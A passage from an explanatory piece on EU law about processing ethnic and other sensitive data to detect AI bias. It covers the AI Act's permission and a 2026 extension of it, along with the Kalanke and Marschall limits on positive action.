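European law, by contrast, restricts the data itself. With limited exceptions, EU data protection law forbids organizations from processing information about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. A company that checked its model for ethnic bias in order to comply with another law could therefore violate data protection law.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, including data on race, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organizations, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. An amendment in 2026 extended the permission to organizations that use AI and to systems that are not high-risk.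 The extension makes sense because some disparities arise only in deployment, where the developer may never see them.

The rule answers more clearly than American law whether a company may look at ethnic data to find bias, but it does not settle what the company may do next. Permission to process the data is no defense if the finished system treats people differently by ethnic origin, which is normally direct discrimination. EU equality law lets member states adopt "positive action" for disadvantaged groups, but the Court of Justice has limited it. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a German rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for jobs in which they were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because an employer could still choose a man based on his individual circumstances. Automatic separate cutoffs for ethnic groups look more like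 the rule rejected in *Kalanke*.

Many European organizations also face a practical obstacle because they have never collected ethnic data. If they estimate it from names and addresses, they introduce errors like those in Meta's estimates, and they may have to label people who never agreed to be classified.
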